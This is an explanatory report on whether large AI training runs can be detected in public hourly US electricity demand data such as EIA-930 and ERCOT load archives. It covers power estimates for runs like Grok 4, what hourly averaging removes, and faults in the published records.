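# Detecting large AI training runs in public hourly electricity demand data

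## The question and the background it needs

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. In a large run, thousands of linked chips work together for weeks or months and use a great deal of electricity. In the United States, grid operators post each region's hourly electricity use, and the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal agency for energy statistics, collects the figures in a dataset called EIA-930 that anyone can download. The question is whether someone with only those figures could tell that a large training run had started, stopped, or taken place. The answer depends on how visible one site's power use remains after demand is averaged over each hour and added up across a region.

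### Power, energy and regions

Power is the rate of energy use. Engineers measure a large site's power in megawatts (MW) and the energy it uses in megawatt-hours (MWh). A data center that draws a steady 100 MW uses 100 MWh in an hour, 2,400 MWh in a day and 72,000 MWh in a 30-day month. Public hourly demand figures give the average power drawn in a region over each hour, so this data center adds 100 MW to every figure for as long as it runs. These averages don't show changes within the hour. If the data center drew 100 MW for half an hour and nothing for the other half, it would add 50 MW, the same as a site drawing a steady 50 MW.

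Public demand data cover the territories of balancing authorities, the organizations that keep supply and demand equal, moment by moment, in their parts of the grid. One is the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state. Some balancing authorities also publish demand for load zones, which are smaller parts of their territory. Each published number is a total for all the homes, shops, factories and other customers in the area, with no separate figure for any customer. A data center that runs on its own power plants behind the grid's meters (on-site generation) may not be included in the total.

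The choice of region considerably changes the odds of detection. A 100 MW data center is 0.2 percent of demand in a territory that averages 50,000 MW, a round number for illustration, but 5 percent in a load zone that averages 2,000 MW.

Inference means running a finished model to answer users' requests. Companies do it on many of the same chips they use for training, and often in the same buildings.

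### Three claims that need different evidence

Suppose hourly demand in one load zone rises by 150 MW in the second week of March and stays up. An analyst might draw any of three conclusions.

The mildest claim, the new-load claim, is that some customer in the zone now draws about 150 MW more than it did before. To support it, the analyst has to rule out weather, the calendar, ordinary growth and data errors as explanations. This is mostly statistics, and the demand data provide much of the evidence needed.

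The data-center claim is the further claim that the customer is an AI data center, but other customers also draw a lot of power around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how international agreements on AI might be enforced, list smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, and big hospital and university campuses. Cryptocurrency mines do too. The EIA had identified 137 of them in the United States by 2024, with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW and single sites of up to 500 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the local utility can see a constant load of 10 MW but cannot tell from its size alone that it is AI, because these other customers draw similar amounts. A 150 MW load is too large for a hospital but could still be a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine. Even a confirmed data center may not be training AI. *Hardware-Level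 Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists climate simulation, molecular dynamics and financial modelling as work that power readings alone cannot distinguish from AI training.

The last claim, the training claim, is that the AI data center is carrying out a training run rather than, say, inference. In training, all the chips compute at once and then exchange results, drawing less power during the exchange. This cycle repeats about once a second, so the whole site's power draw rises and falls with it. Inference has no such shared cycle, because requests arrive when users send them.

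Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector that follows this pulse even as its speed drifts. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the detector caught at least 96 percent of runs with a 1 percent false alarm rate. They tested it on simulated power traces because they had no measurements from a real facility with many chips. They also note that it detects a periodic schedule, so other equipment with a similar cycle sets it off too. The method needs a meter at the facility that takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. A public hourly figure averages over 3,600 seconds and every other customer in the region, which removes the pulse. An analyst with hourly regional data therefore has to support the training claim with other evidence, such as how long the load lasted or what the company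 said and when.

The three claims don't strictly build on one another, because the training claim can be true when the new-load claim is false. A company can begin a training run on chips that were busy with inference, or with an earlier run, the day before, and demand may then hardly change. A flat series is therefore weak evidence that nobody is training.

### Why people ask

Interest in detecting large training runs comes mainly from proposals to regulate them. Such rules usually set a threshold in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps of a computation. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to notify the government before a run above such a threshold. A draft treaty by researchers, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*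 (2025), would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of those above 10²².

A threshold is of little use if nobody can tell when a developer has crossed it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives the example of a law that requires safety measures during training. A court can punish a firm for breaking that law only if someone finds out. Finding out is called verification, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is keeping to the rules, typically by detecting violations.

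Most of the available tools need someone's permission. Inspectors have to be let into the building, and on-chip logging works only if the chips support it and the owner has not tampered with it. Monitoring electricity is attractive because it might not need permission. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) class energy monitoring among the methods that one country can use on another with little or no access. They cite a precedent from economics, in which researchers compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption and suggested that the growth figures were too high. For AI, they propose using a data center's energy use to estimate roughly how many FLOP it has performed, and they warn that coarse measurements may catch only large violations.

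Their energy data, though, would come from measuring devices or from "grid data obtained via espionage". Koopmanschap and Barten found power monitoring in five of the eight proposals for international agreements that they compared, but the monitoring they describe relies on utility records and so needs the utility's cooperation. Anyone can get the American hourly figures immediately, without spying, the utility's help or the data center operator's knowledge. In that respect they resemble the news reports and social media posts that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists among the ways of finding hidden construction. But the figures are totals, and they don't show the individual customer's demand, which is what a verifier wants to see.

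### Conspicuous buildings, crowded totals

Sastry and colleagues argued in February 2024 that computing hardware is governments' best means of controlling AI because, unlike data or algorithms, it is physical. They described AI supercomputers as "highly detectable" because they contain tens of thousands of chips, occupy buildings as large as several football fields, need heavy cooling equipment, cost up to several billion dollars to build, and go through a complicated process to obtain permits and a power supply. Their example was a cluster of 20,000 H100s, then Nvidia's leading AI chip, that Amazon's cloud business had announced. A server with eight of these chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster would need more than 25 MW, not counting cooling, storage or networking. They also cited an estimate that only about 140 data centers in the world had a capacity above 100 MW in 2023.

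Others have since taken the same view. According to the draft treaty, sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide and detectable from "their physical footprint and power draw", and intelligence services could probably locate sites a tenth that size. Scher and Thiergart include "power grid analysis" in their catalogue of methods and note that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW.

All of this is about finding a building by any means, largely satellites, permits and construction crews. Sastry and colleagues say that finding a data center does not reveal which models are on it, so their argument supports the data-center claim but not the training claim. The two claims are far apart because a lot of AI computing is inference. They cite a Google estimate that inference used 60 percent of the company's machine-learning energy in 2019, 2020 and 2021.

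A site that is conspicuous on the ground may not be conspicuous in a regional total. On a hot afternoon, air conditioning can add thousands of megawatts to a large region's demand within a few hours, which would hide Amazon's 25 MW. Spreading a run over several places makes it even harder to detect. In an appendix that recommends tracking chips instead of data centers, Scher and Thiergart consider a state that splits 100,000 chips among 20 sites. Each site's 5,000 chips would draw about 6 MW, roughly what 5,500 American homes use, and they judge this too small to be useful for detection. They add that the work AI chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so a fixed amount of computing needs less power over time.

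That objection is weaker in the American case for two reasons. First, Scher and Thiergart assume a government that is cheating on a treaty and will pay extra to hide, and they allow that watching data centers may be enough in a less adversarial setting, such as domestic regulation. Second, Sastry and colleagues estimate that the computing used in the largest runs doubles about every six months, or quadruples each year, which is much faster than the 1.6-fold yearly gain in energy efficiency. While that continues, the biggest sites will draw more power each year even though a given amount of computing draws less.

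Whether hourly public data could reveal a banned training run depends heavily on where the limit is set. By the draft treaty's estimate, 16 H100s would need two years to reach its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Two eight-chip servers use about 360 MWh in that time, so finishing the same run in 30 days with more chips would draw about half a megawatt, too little to detect in any regional total. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten tabulate set the ban at 10²⁷ FLOP. The same calculation for that limit gives about 500 MW for a month, or less on newer chips, which might be detectable in hourly public data.

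To estimate the chance of detecting a training run, an analyst has to work out what the run would look like in hourly averages, pick the published series in which it would stand out most, and subtract the part of demand that weather, the calendar and growth explain. The analyst then tests the remainder for lasting changes, and tries the same test on changes whose dates are already known. It makes sense to ask which facility caused a change, and what its chips were doing, only after these steps.

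## What a training run looks like in hourly averages

To look for a training run in regional demand, an analyst needs to know roughly how many megawatts it adds and what pattern that added load makes in hourly averages. Developers don't always disclose enough to work out a run's power, but when they give the number of chips, a few multiplications produce a rough estimate.

### From chips to megawatts

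Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group estimates data center size, calculates a site's power from its number of chips. It multiplies that number by the server power per chip, which includes each chip's share of the processors, memory and networking around it, and then by 1.14 to account for the rest of the computing equipment. The result is the site's IT (information technology) power. Multiplying this by the ratio of the facility's peak power to its IT power, which accounts for cooling and losses in power conversion, gives the facility's peak power. Epoch AI uses a ratio of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else unless it has better information.

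These figures are all maximums, but an hourly series records what a site actually draws. Epoch AI assumes the average draw during training is about three quarters of the peak.

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is a good example because Epoch AI has published each factor in its estimate. The run used about 246 million H100-hours, each equal to one Nvidia H100 chip running for an hour. An H100 draws at most 700 watts. Multiplying that by 2.03 for the other computing hardware, 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and 0.75 to convert peak power to average gives about 1.28 kilowatts (kW) per chip, or about 310 gigawatt-hours for the whole run.

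The height of the step in demand depends on how fast xAI used that energy. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI, reports that xAI trained Grok 3 and Grok 4 on at least 100,000 H100s in Memphis, but that the number online for Grok 4 is unclear. The run would have lasted 102 days at an average of about 128 MW with 100,000 chips, or 51 days at about 256 MW with 200,000.

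A more recent run used newer chips. OpenAI said that it built GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, with its largest training run so far, using more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive said that they were Grace Blackwell chips (The Next Web, 2026). Another site with the same hardware gives an estimate of the power per chip. xAI's parent company told investors that the first cluster at Colossus 2, its second large site in the Memphis area, had about 110,000 of these processors and 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI (2026) interprets the 210 MW as server power, which gives 1.91 kW per chip.

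| | Grok 4 (2025) | GPT-6 Astra (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips (at least) | 100,000 H100 | 100,000 Grace Blackwell |
| Computing equipment, per chip | 1.42 kW | 2.18 kW |
| Factor for cooling and conversion | 1.2 | 1.2 to 1.4 |
| Peak draw | 171 MW | 261 to 305 MW |
| Average draw at three quarters of peak | 128 MW | 196 to 229 MW |

The Grok column is a little high at the peak, since EPRI gives the Memphis site's peak capacity as about 150 MW. The Astra column could be low, because "more than 100,000" has no upper limit. Both columns fit the longer trend. EPRI puts the cluster used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in early 2023, at 22 MW, and the largest runs of mid-2025 at 100 to 150 MW. Epoch AI finds that the power of the largest runs has grown 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, 150 MW in 2025 becomes 330 MW in 2026, somewhat above the table's range. If the trend holds, the largest runs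 will draw 4 to 16 GW by 2030, although Epoch AI did not model in detail whether anyone could supply that much.

The rest of this section uses 200 MW as a reasonable round figure for the average power draw of a leading 2026 training run at a single site.

### Announced capacity and actual draw

Using the capacity in a press release or a list of large data centers instead of doing the arithmetic gives too high an estimate, often by a factor of two.

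The clearest public evidence is a set of slides from Texas, *ERCOT Forecasting Large Load Behavior in Operations* (Butler, 2025). The slides list data centers with 2,805 MW of approved capacity. The most ERCOT had ever observed them draw was 1,397 MW, about half. All of them were already connected and running, so unbuilt projects don't explain the gap. The figures date from February 2025, cover all types of data centers, and leave out customers of the municipal and cooperative utilities that did not join the state's retail market. ERCOT had 23,954 MW of demand in those utilities' territories that it could not sort by type.

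AI data centers typically use less power than their capacity, partly because of how engineers size them. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026), a study of the cost of different power supplies, sizes a facility's equipment for the sum of the maximum draws of all its servers, because the wiring and transformers must be able to carry that load. The servers seldom all reach their maximum at once. Epoch AI says that the 99 AI data centers it tracks typically use an average of 60 to 80 percent of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. Companies also fill their sites in stages, over months or years, so a site approved for 1,000 MW may have chips for only half of that.

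Capacity estimates also vary. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) reports that on 28 October 2026 the group raised its IT power estimate for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, from 421 to 618 MW, because it now counted twice as many of one type of chip there. Nine days later, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) listed the site at 824 MW. That page also lists Colossus 2 at 946 MW, whereas Epoch AI's main data page lists it at 1,246 MW. Epoch AI says that about 80 percent of its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the true figure for a site listed at 824 MW could easily be anywhere from 590 to 1,150 MW.

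Even a correct capacity figure describes a whole site, and Epoch AI warns that a site may run many jobs at once or divide its chips among several users. By the arithmetic above, 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips need about 218 MW of IT power, about a quarter of the 824 MW that Epoch AI now credits to Abilene. A training run on that many chips would therefore cause a much smaller step in demand than the site's capacity suggests.

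### What averaging removes

Power dips once a second during training while the chips exchange results, and a simple calculation shows how much of this variation could remain in an hourly average.

Suppose the power swings smoothly between an amount A above its mean and the same amount below it, f times a second, and a meter averages over T seconds. Every complete cycle uses as much extra energy in its upper half as it saves in its lower half, so it cancels out. Only the incomplete cycle left over in the window can move the average. The most it can contribute is the extra energy of one upper half-cycle, which is A/(πf). Spread over the whole window, that is

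A / (πfT).

If power swings 100 MW either side of its mean once a second (f = 1 Hz), averaging over an hour (T = 3,600 s) makes πfT about 11,300 and leaves a swing of at most 9 kW, which is less than five Grace Blackwell chips and their servers draw. The remaining swing reaches that limit only in the worst case. Kimpson and colleagues calculate the exact surviving fraction, |sin(πfT)/(πfT)|, which is zero whenever the window holds a whole number of cycles.

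The same expression shows which variations do get through. The table assumes a swing of 100 MW either side of the mean throughout.

| Length of one cycle | Most that survives in an hourly average |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.009 MW |
| 1 minute | 0.5 MW |
| 10 minutes | 5 MW |
| 2 hours | 64 MW |
| 1 day | 99.7 MW |

Power swings in an actual run are smaller than 100 MW either way and less smooth. The best-known model of them is in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), which examines whether AI data centers could disturb the grid. In this model, the computing phase takes up 55 to 80 percent of each cycle, and power drops by about 30 percent during the exchange. For the Astra run, that would be a swing of at most about 90 MW, or 45 MW either side of the middle, which leaves about 4 kW in the hourly average. The abrupt edges of a real cycle could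 raise this by half, but it would still be negligible next to a region's thousands of megawatts.

Averaging over much less than an hour can hide the pulse. Kimpson and colleagues' detector found 94 percent of simulated runs when each reading averaged over half a second, but 32 percent when each averaged over a full second, because one second is close to the length of the cycle. With one reading every two seconds, it did no better than chance.

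Grid engineers have faster measurements that do not appear in hourly demand data. *Monitoring Oscillations from Large Data Centers* (Jenkins, 2026), a post for the US Department of Energy, describes phasor measurement units, which track voltage and current at key points of the grid. These units detect slow oscillations from data centers well but miss or distort the fastest ones. To measure those, engineers need recordings of the raw electrical waveform.

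Hourly averaging preserves the mean level of the pulse, which in Ko and Zhu's model is about 90 percent of the level during the computing phase. An analyst with hourly data can use only that mean and any changes slow enough to alter it.

### The start, the plateau and the end

A large job starts almost instantly compared with the one-hour intervals in the data. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), which argues for designing AI data centers and power grids together, describes jumps of tens to hundreds of megawatts per second when thousands of chips begin a job at the same moment. Suppose a 200 MW run begins at 2:40 p.m. on chips that had been switched off. It adds 67 MW to the average for the hour from 2 to 3 p.m., because it runs for a third of that hour, and 200 MW to the average for each full hour it runs after that. A chart would show a partial rise for one hour, followed by a plateau.

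Two papers treat the plateau as roughly flat. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* models training as a constant load with random noise of 8 percent either way, or up to 16 MW on a 200 MW run, and calls this an idealization. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the engineering problems, likens training at hourly resolution to a large and fairly firm industrial load that lasts from several days to several months.

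*Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity* (2026) reports load factors (average load divided by peak load) for a single day, using synthetic profiles from a tool that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory built. The load factor was 98.68 percent for training, 92.28 percent for inference and 95.38 percent for a mixture of the two. With a peak of 200 MW, the training site would average 197 MW over the day and the inference site 185 MW. This small difference would be hard to see inside a regional total, so a flat profile is poor evidence that a site is training rather than answering users.

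*Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (2026) gets closer to a real fleet than those modeled profiles do. It reconstructs the hourly demand of 155,410 AI chips over 185 days, using a record of what the chips were doing and a model of their power use. The fleet averaged about 56 MW. Within a day, its highest and lowest hours differed by 3.4 MW on average, or 6 percent. Over the whole period the load factor was only 0.82, partly because demand rose from 46 MW in the first week to 64 MW in the last, in steps as the operator added capacity.

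This fleet drew only about 360 watts per chip, a small fraction of the Astra figure, and mixed training with online inference, so demand at a leading site devoted to one training run may well be flatter. The steps in the fleet's demand are still a reason for caution. When an operator switches on another block of chips, demand rises suddenly and stays higher, whatever work the chips do. In hourly data, that rise looks exactly like the start of a training run.

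A training run's load is nearly constant, so it adds as much to demand at four in the morning as at four in the afternoon. Most other growth in demand varies with the time of day. New air conditioners, for example, add far more on a hot afternoon than on a cool night. An equal rise at all hours is therefore a better sign of a large round-the-clock customer than a rise in the daily peak, though that customer could also be a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine.

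Runs also stop and restart. Developers regularly save the state of the model, called a checkpoint, so that a failure doesn't destroy weeks of work, and power drops while the chips save. *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Power Grids and AI Data Centers* (2026) cites a measurement by NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, on a 50 MW block of a 200 MW training data center. At its fastest, the block's power changed quickly enough to go from full load to zero in about half a second. Such rapid changes alarm grid operators, but a 100 MW drop that lasts three minutes lowers the hour's average by only 5 MW.

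If a failure stops a 200 MW run for six hours, the series shows a six-hour drop, unless the operator has other work ready for the idle chips. Milder faults could cause smaller drops. Kimpson and colleagues cite reports from production clusters in which overheating chips and congested network links slowed a job by tens of percent, for anything from tens of seconds to hours, and power would probably fall somewhat too. None of these drops reliably identifies training, because data center load also falls for reasons unrelated to the computing. In July 2024 about 1,500 MW of data center load in Northern Virginia dropped off the grid within seconds, which *From Barrier to Bridge* attributes to the load's sensitivity to voltage.

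Electricity demand often won't fall as much at the end of a run as it rose at the start, because chips are too expensive to leave idle and developers have plenty of other uses for them. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) shows estimates for three developers (OpenAI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai) in which the final training run took less than a quarter of the computing they bought for research and development. The rest went on experiments and on models that were never released. A company with that much other work can fill the chips again within hours of a run's end. The fall at the end of a run may therefore be small or missing, even if the first rise at a new site was easy to see.

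### When the chips were already busy

A new site adds its whole power draw to the regional total, but a training run on chips that were already running inference adds only the difference between training and inference power. Such a run is much easier to detect when that difference is large.

Nobody seems to have published measurements of a training run's hourly average power demand at a large site. Ko and Zhu wrote in 2025 that measurements for the newest data centers were not yet public, and they built their model from research papers and data on scientific supercomputers. Only assumptions and some measurements of smaller systems are available.

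Kimpson and colleagues assume, for each chip, 250 watts of constant overhead and up to 850 watts for computation. In their model, training uses about 90 percent of the 850 watts on average and inference uses 50 percent, so the totals are roughly 1,020 watts per chip for training and 675 for inference. Switching a chip from inference to training would thus add about 340 watts, a third of the training total. Starting a 200 MW training run would raise demand by about 67 MW if the chips had been running inference, and by the full 200 MW if the site was newly powered.

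They chose these amplitudes to give their detector a hard test, and did not check the inference model against measured traces. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* describes the power needs of training and inference as comparable, which would make the step from inference to training close to zero. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), however, scales up measurements of generative AI workloads to whole facilities and expects inference sites to run at lower average utilization, because users would notice the delay if every server were fully loaded. The step could therefore range from almost nothing to about a third of the run's power, and perhaps more where the servers had been running at half capacity.

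If the chips were already running experiments or an earlier training run, the step would be even smaller. Epoch AI found in 2025 that AI's power use was split roughly equally among training, experiments and inference, so all these cases are common.

The leading runs are so large that they probably displace other computing, at least at a company whose fleet isn't growing quickly. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate by an Epoch AI researcher that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of that year, and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 of them and probably more. A run of that size would likely have used about half the fleet for three months. He thought that would be irresponsible, since the company needed the chips for inference and experiments. A developer who went ahead anyway would be taking chips from other uses, so total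 electricity demand in the region would change little.

The fleets have grown since. The Next Web quotes Nvidia's chief executive as saying that another 400,000 chips were "coming online next" for OpenAI. While companies keep expanding like this, many large runs will start on newly installed chips and will come with a large step in demand. But the step shows when the chips were installed, and the run may begin weeks later if the company uses them for something else first. Dating the run from the step would then put the start of training too early.

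### A run on several sites

Everything so far assumes that the run is at one site. Developers increasingly have reason to split runs, because few locations can supply several hundred megawatts at short notice. EPRI reports that developers have already synchronized training across data centers 15 to 50 miles apart, and Epoch AI says that Google DeepMind has trained models across several campuses. Ostrovsky expects more runs to be split across sites linked by fiber-optic cable as their power demand approaches the output of the largest power plants.

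When a run is split between two sites, the boundaries of the published regions matter more than the distance between the sites. Two sites 30 miles apart may well lie in the same balancing authority, whose total then includes the whole run, but a load zone might contain only one of them.

When the sites do fall in different regions, each region shows only part of the increase in demand. Suppose a company splits a 300 MW run evenly among three regions whose demand has the same amount of random variation. Demand rises by 100 MW in each, so the step is a third as large relative to the noise as it would be if the whole run were in one region. An analyst who knows which three regions to look at can add their series together and recover the full 300 MW. If the regions' noise is independent, the combined noise is larger than one region's by only the square root of three, about 1.7, so the ratio of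 step to noise is about 58 percent of what it would be at a single site. Detection is harder if the regions are neighbors, because they share weather and their variations are not really independent. It is also harder if the analyst doesn't know the regions beforehand and has to try many combinations, which makes false alarms more likely.

xAI's Colossus shows how this can work out in practice. According to the newsletter Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, it had grown by early 2026 into three data centers on both sides of the border between Tennessee and Mississippi, with about 770,000 chips. Only one of the three draws firm power from the grid, and the other two run on a gas plant that xAI built for itself. If xAI spread one run over all three, the power for two of the sites would not pass through the grid's meters, and adding regions together would not bring it back.

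## Which public series to use, and what each leaves out

A 200 MW run is usually easiest to detect in the smallest published demand total that covers its site. Small areas often have shorter and messier records, though, and the public totals can miss power that a data center generates for itself.

### The candidate series

EIA-930 is the natural starting point because it covers the whole country except Alaska and Hawaii in one format. Catalyst Cooperative's *EIA Form 930*, a guide by a group that cleans and republishes public energy data, lists the hourly data as demand, the operator's day-ahead demand forecast, power plant output, and electricity flows to and from neighboring areas. Balancing authority totals begin in July 2015. Since July 2018, some of the larger balancing authorities have also reported demand by sub-region, which can be a load zone, a weather zone or one utility's territory.

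The sub-regions vary a lot in size. PJM, which runs the grid from New Jersey to parts of Illinois, reports demand for about twenty zones, including that of the utility Dominion, which is home to Northern Virginia's data centers. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), on the Great Plains, reports demand by member utility. The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which covers much of the Midwest and part of the South, reports only a few large groupings, and the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) reports only its total.

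EIA's reporting instructions (EIA, 2022) require each balancing authority to submit its demand within 60 minutes of the end of each hour. A second file, due by 7 a.m. Eastern time the next day, repeats the day's demand and adds generation and total flows. Sub-regional demand may take up to a month, and only operators that calculate it in the normal course of business have to report it. EIA updates its public online grid monitor every hour with the previous hour's demand (EIA, 2020).

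The early figures can be wrong. An operator that doesn't have final data on time sends its best estimate and corrects it within three days, or as soon as the actual data arrive. If it discovers an unexpected error of more than 10 MWh in any hour, it has 30 days to resubmit. A 200 MW run uses 20 times that much in an hour, so the smaller errors that operators may leave uncorrected don't matter here, but larger ones can stay in the data for weeks. Because a big run lasts weeks or months, waiting for the corrections is fine if the aim is only to find out whether it took place, but detecting it in progress means working with figures that may still change.

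Texas has a much longer record in ERCOT's *Hourly Load Data Archives*, which go back to 1995 with a gap in 2001. Since April 2003 the archives have divided the state's main grid into the same eight weather zones. Before that ERCOT reported by 11 control areas, so the older figures don't line up with the newer ones. ERCOT publishes each month's data around the 9th of the next month, after it has processed settlement, the accounting of what each company owes.

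ERCOT also posts faster figures on its *Load* page, which has daily reports of the previous day's hourly demand by weather zone, forecast zone and study area, three ways of dividing the same territory. ERCOT created the weather-zone report because users asked for it. *Report of Hourly Actual System Load by Weather Zone* (2012), a request to change ERCOT's market rules, explained that the numbers were already on the website but in a display that users couldn't download. In the Northeast, ISO New England's *Energy, Load, and Demand Reports* let users select hourly demand by load zone and date.

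| Series | Areas | Record begins | Appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIA-930 totals | Balancing authorities | July 2015 | About an hour after each hour |
| EIA-930 sub-regions | Parts of some larger balancing authorities | July 2018 | Within a month |
| ERCOT daily reports | Weather zones, forecast zones, study areas | After August 2012 for weather zones | Next day |
| ERCOT archive | Eight weather zones | April 2003 | About the 9th of the next month |

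Joining these series, for example by using ERCOT's archive for the past and its daily reports for the last few weeks, is risky because the archive uses settled figures and the daily reports don't. If the two differ by 1 percent in a zone that averages 2,000 MW, the joined series will have an artificial step of 20 MW on the date where they meet. An analyst who needs both should first compare them over a few months in which both exist and correct for the difference.

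### How a balancing authority arrives at its demand

Nobody adds up customers' meters to get hourly demand. A balancing authority calculates it from two things that it does measure continuously. Net generation (NG) is the output of the power plants in its territory, and total interchange (TI) is the net flow out across the lines to its neighbors, measured by meters on those lines. Demand (D) is the difference:

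D = NG − TI.

If the plants in a territory produce 10,000 MW and 500 MW of it flows out to neighbors, demand inside is 9,500 MW. If 500 MW flows in instead, TI is −500 MW and demand is 10,500 MW.

An analyst can check a jump in demand against the area's generation and imports, which a plain series of customers' consumption wouldn't allow. If a new 200 MW data center starts drawing power, the area's generation and imports must together rise by 200 MW. If imports rise, the neighbors should report larger exports over the same hours. A 200 MW jump in one area's imports that no neighbor's record matches is more likely to come from a faulty meter or a change in reporting than from a new customer.

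The check works better on changes than on levels, because neighbors' figures often disagree. In an example from Catalyst Cooperative, one balancing authority reports receiving 100 MWh from another that reports sending only 50. According to the users guide of EIA (2016), PJM's interchange figures matched none of its eight neighbors' figures, and MISO's consistently disagreed with those of ten of its eleven neighbors. Both operators were using real-time data that they had not yet reconciled with their neighbors. Those findings are ten years old, and EIA was working with the operators on repairs. A steady disagreement does little harm here, but a sudden 200 MW increase in the disagreement is a warning sign.

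Net generation doesn't include the output of rooftop solar panels or most small generators on local distribution lines, so demand calculated from it also leaves out the power they supply to homes. When a neighborhood installs solar panels, published demand falls on sunny days even if people there use as much electricity as before.

Large batteries raise a similar problem. EIA's instructions give the example of a solar farm that produces 20 MWh in an hour, of which 3 MWh charges a battery, 12 MWh goes to customers and 5 MWh flows to a neighboring area. The balancing authority should report generation of 17 MWh and demand of 12 MWh. If it can't separate the battery, it may instead report generation of 20 MWh and demand of 15 MWh, and put the 3 MWh of charging in a separate field. Both reports satisfy the formula, but an operator that switches methods changes its reported demand even if its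 customers' use stays the same. With several hundred megawatts of batteries, that change could be large. Its hourly pattern would at least differ from a training run's, because batteries charge for a few hours a day and a run draws power around the clock.

### Faults in the record

*Developing reliable hourly electricity demand data through screening and imputation* (Ruggles, Farnham and colleagues, 2020) has the best count of bad values in EIA's hourly demand data. It covers four years of data, downloaded in September 2019, with about 1.9 million hourly values from 54 balancing authorities. About 2.2 percent of the values were missing, and another 0.5 percent were negative or otherwise implausible.

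Individual areas differ widely from those averages. Eleven of the 54 balancing authorities lacked more than 1,000 hours each, and most of the missing hours belonged to small and mid-sized ones. Ruggles and colleagues left out two others. One of them, the Ohio Valley Electric Corporation, lacked 34 percent of its hours, and over 16 percent of the values it did report were exact copies of the hour before, sometimes for hundreds of hours in a row. This is a problem for anyone looking for a data center, because one would stand out most in a small area. EIA-930 may have improved since 2019, so an analyst should count the gaps in the series they plan to use before relying on it.

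EIA leaves bad values in its data for individual balancing authorities and repairs them only when it adds areas together into regional and national totals. Ruggles and colleagues report that EIA treats a value as anomalous if it is missing, zero, negative, or at least 1.5 times the highest demand the operator has ever reported. In an area whose record is 1,000 MW, a false reading of 1,400 MW would pass. EIA replaces an anomalous value with the operator's own forecast if that is trustworthy, otherwise with the previous hour's demand, or failing that, with demand in the same hour of the previous day. If none of these is usable, the total effectively counts the area as zero. A reporting failure in one area can therefore look like a fall in demand across the region, which makes the regional totals a poor choice for detecting training runs.

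The data faults that matter most for detecting a training run are lasting shifts of the whole series by a plausible amount, because they look just like a large new customer. Missing hours and wild spikes matter less because they are easy to see.

An analyst could mistake a merger between balancing authorities for a new load. When the Ohio Valley Electric Corporation joined PJM on 1 December 2018, its own series ended and PJM's territory gained demand that averaged less than 500 MW. Catalyst Cooperative notes that many smaller balancing authorities have joined SPP and MISO over the years, and that their old codes now appear among the sub-regions. This sometimes lets an analyst follow the same territory before and after a merger.

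Accounting changes are harder to spot. EIA wants demand to reflect what physically happens inside an area's boundary, but utilities often use arrangements called dynamic schedules and pseudo-ties to count a power plant or customer in one area as part of another. EIA asks operators to ignore these arrangements when reporting, but in 2016 the Bonneville Power Administration, which sells hydroelectric power in the Pacific Northwest, was still including them and working on a plan to stop. EIA warned in its guide that switching to physical reporting involved significant changes in demand for some operators. Such a switch would permanently change the level of the series at all hours of the day.

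Clock errors are also common, but they are easier to recognize because they barely change the daily average, whereas a training run raises demand in every hour and therefore raises the average. For example, if demand rises by 1,000 MW during one morning hour and falls by 1,000 MW during one evening hour, a one-hour shift makes the data wrong by 1,000 MW in each of those hours, but in opposite directions. According to EIA's guide, operators struggled with the change to and from daylight saving time, and the resulting one-hour shifts could last for days or months. Some areas also report in a time zone that isn't their own. Using the timestamps in UTC, the world's reference clock, avoids some of these problems, but not operators' own mistakes.

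An analyst who adds series together, for example to look for a run split among several sites, can double-count demand. A balancing authority's total already includes its sub-regions, so adding the Dominion zone to PJM counts Dominion's customers twice. A less obvious overlap appears in *The Cheap Hours Don't Stay Cheap* (Pan, Alexakis and Konstantinou, 2026), a study of how data centers that follow electricity prices would affect the grid. It combines EIA-930 with state-level estimates from another federal form, and warns that the two can cover the same places. It uses the records to describe local patterns and doesn't sum them.

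### A published cleaning procedure

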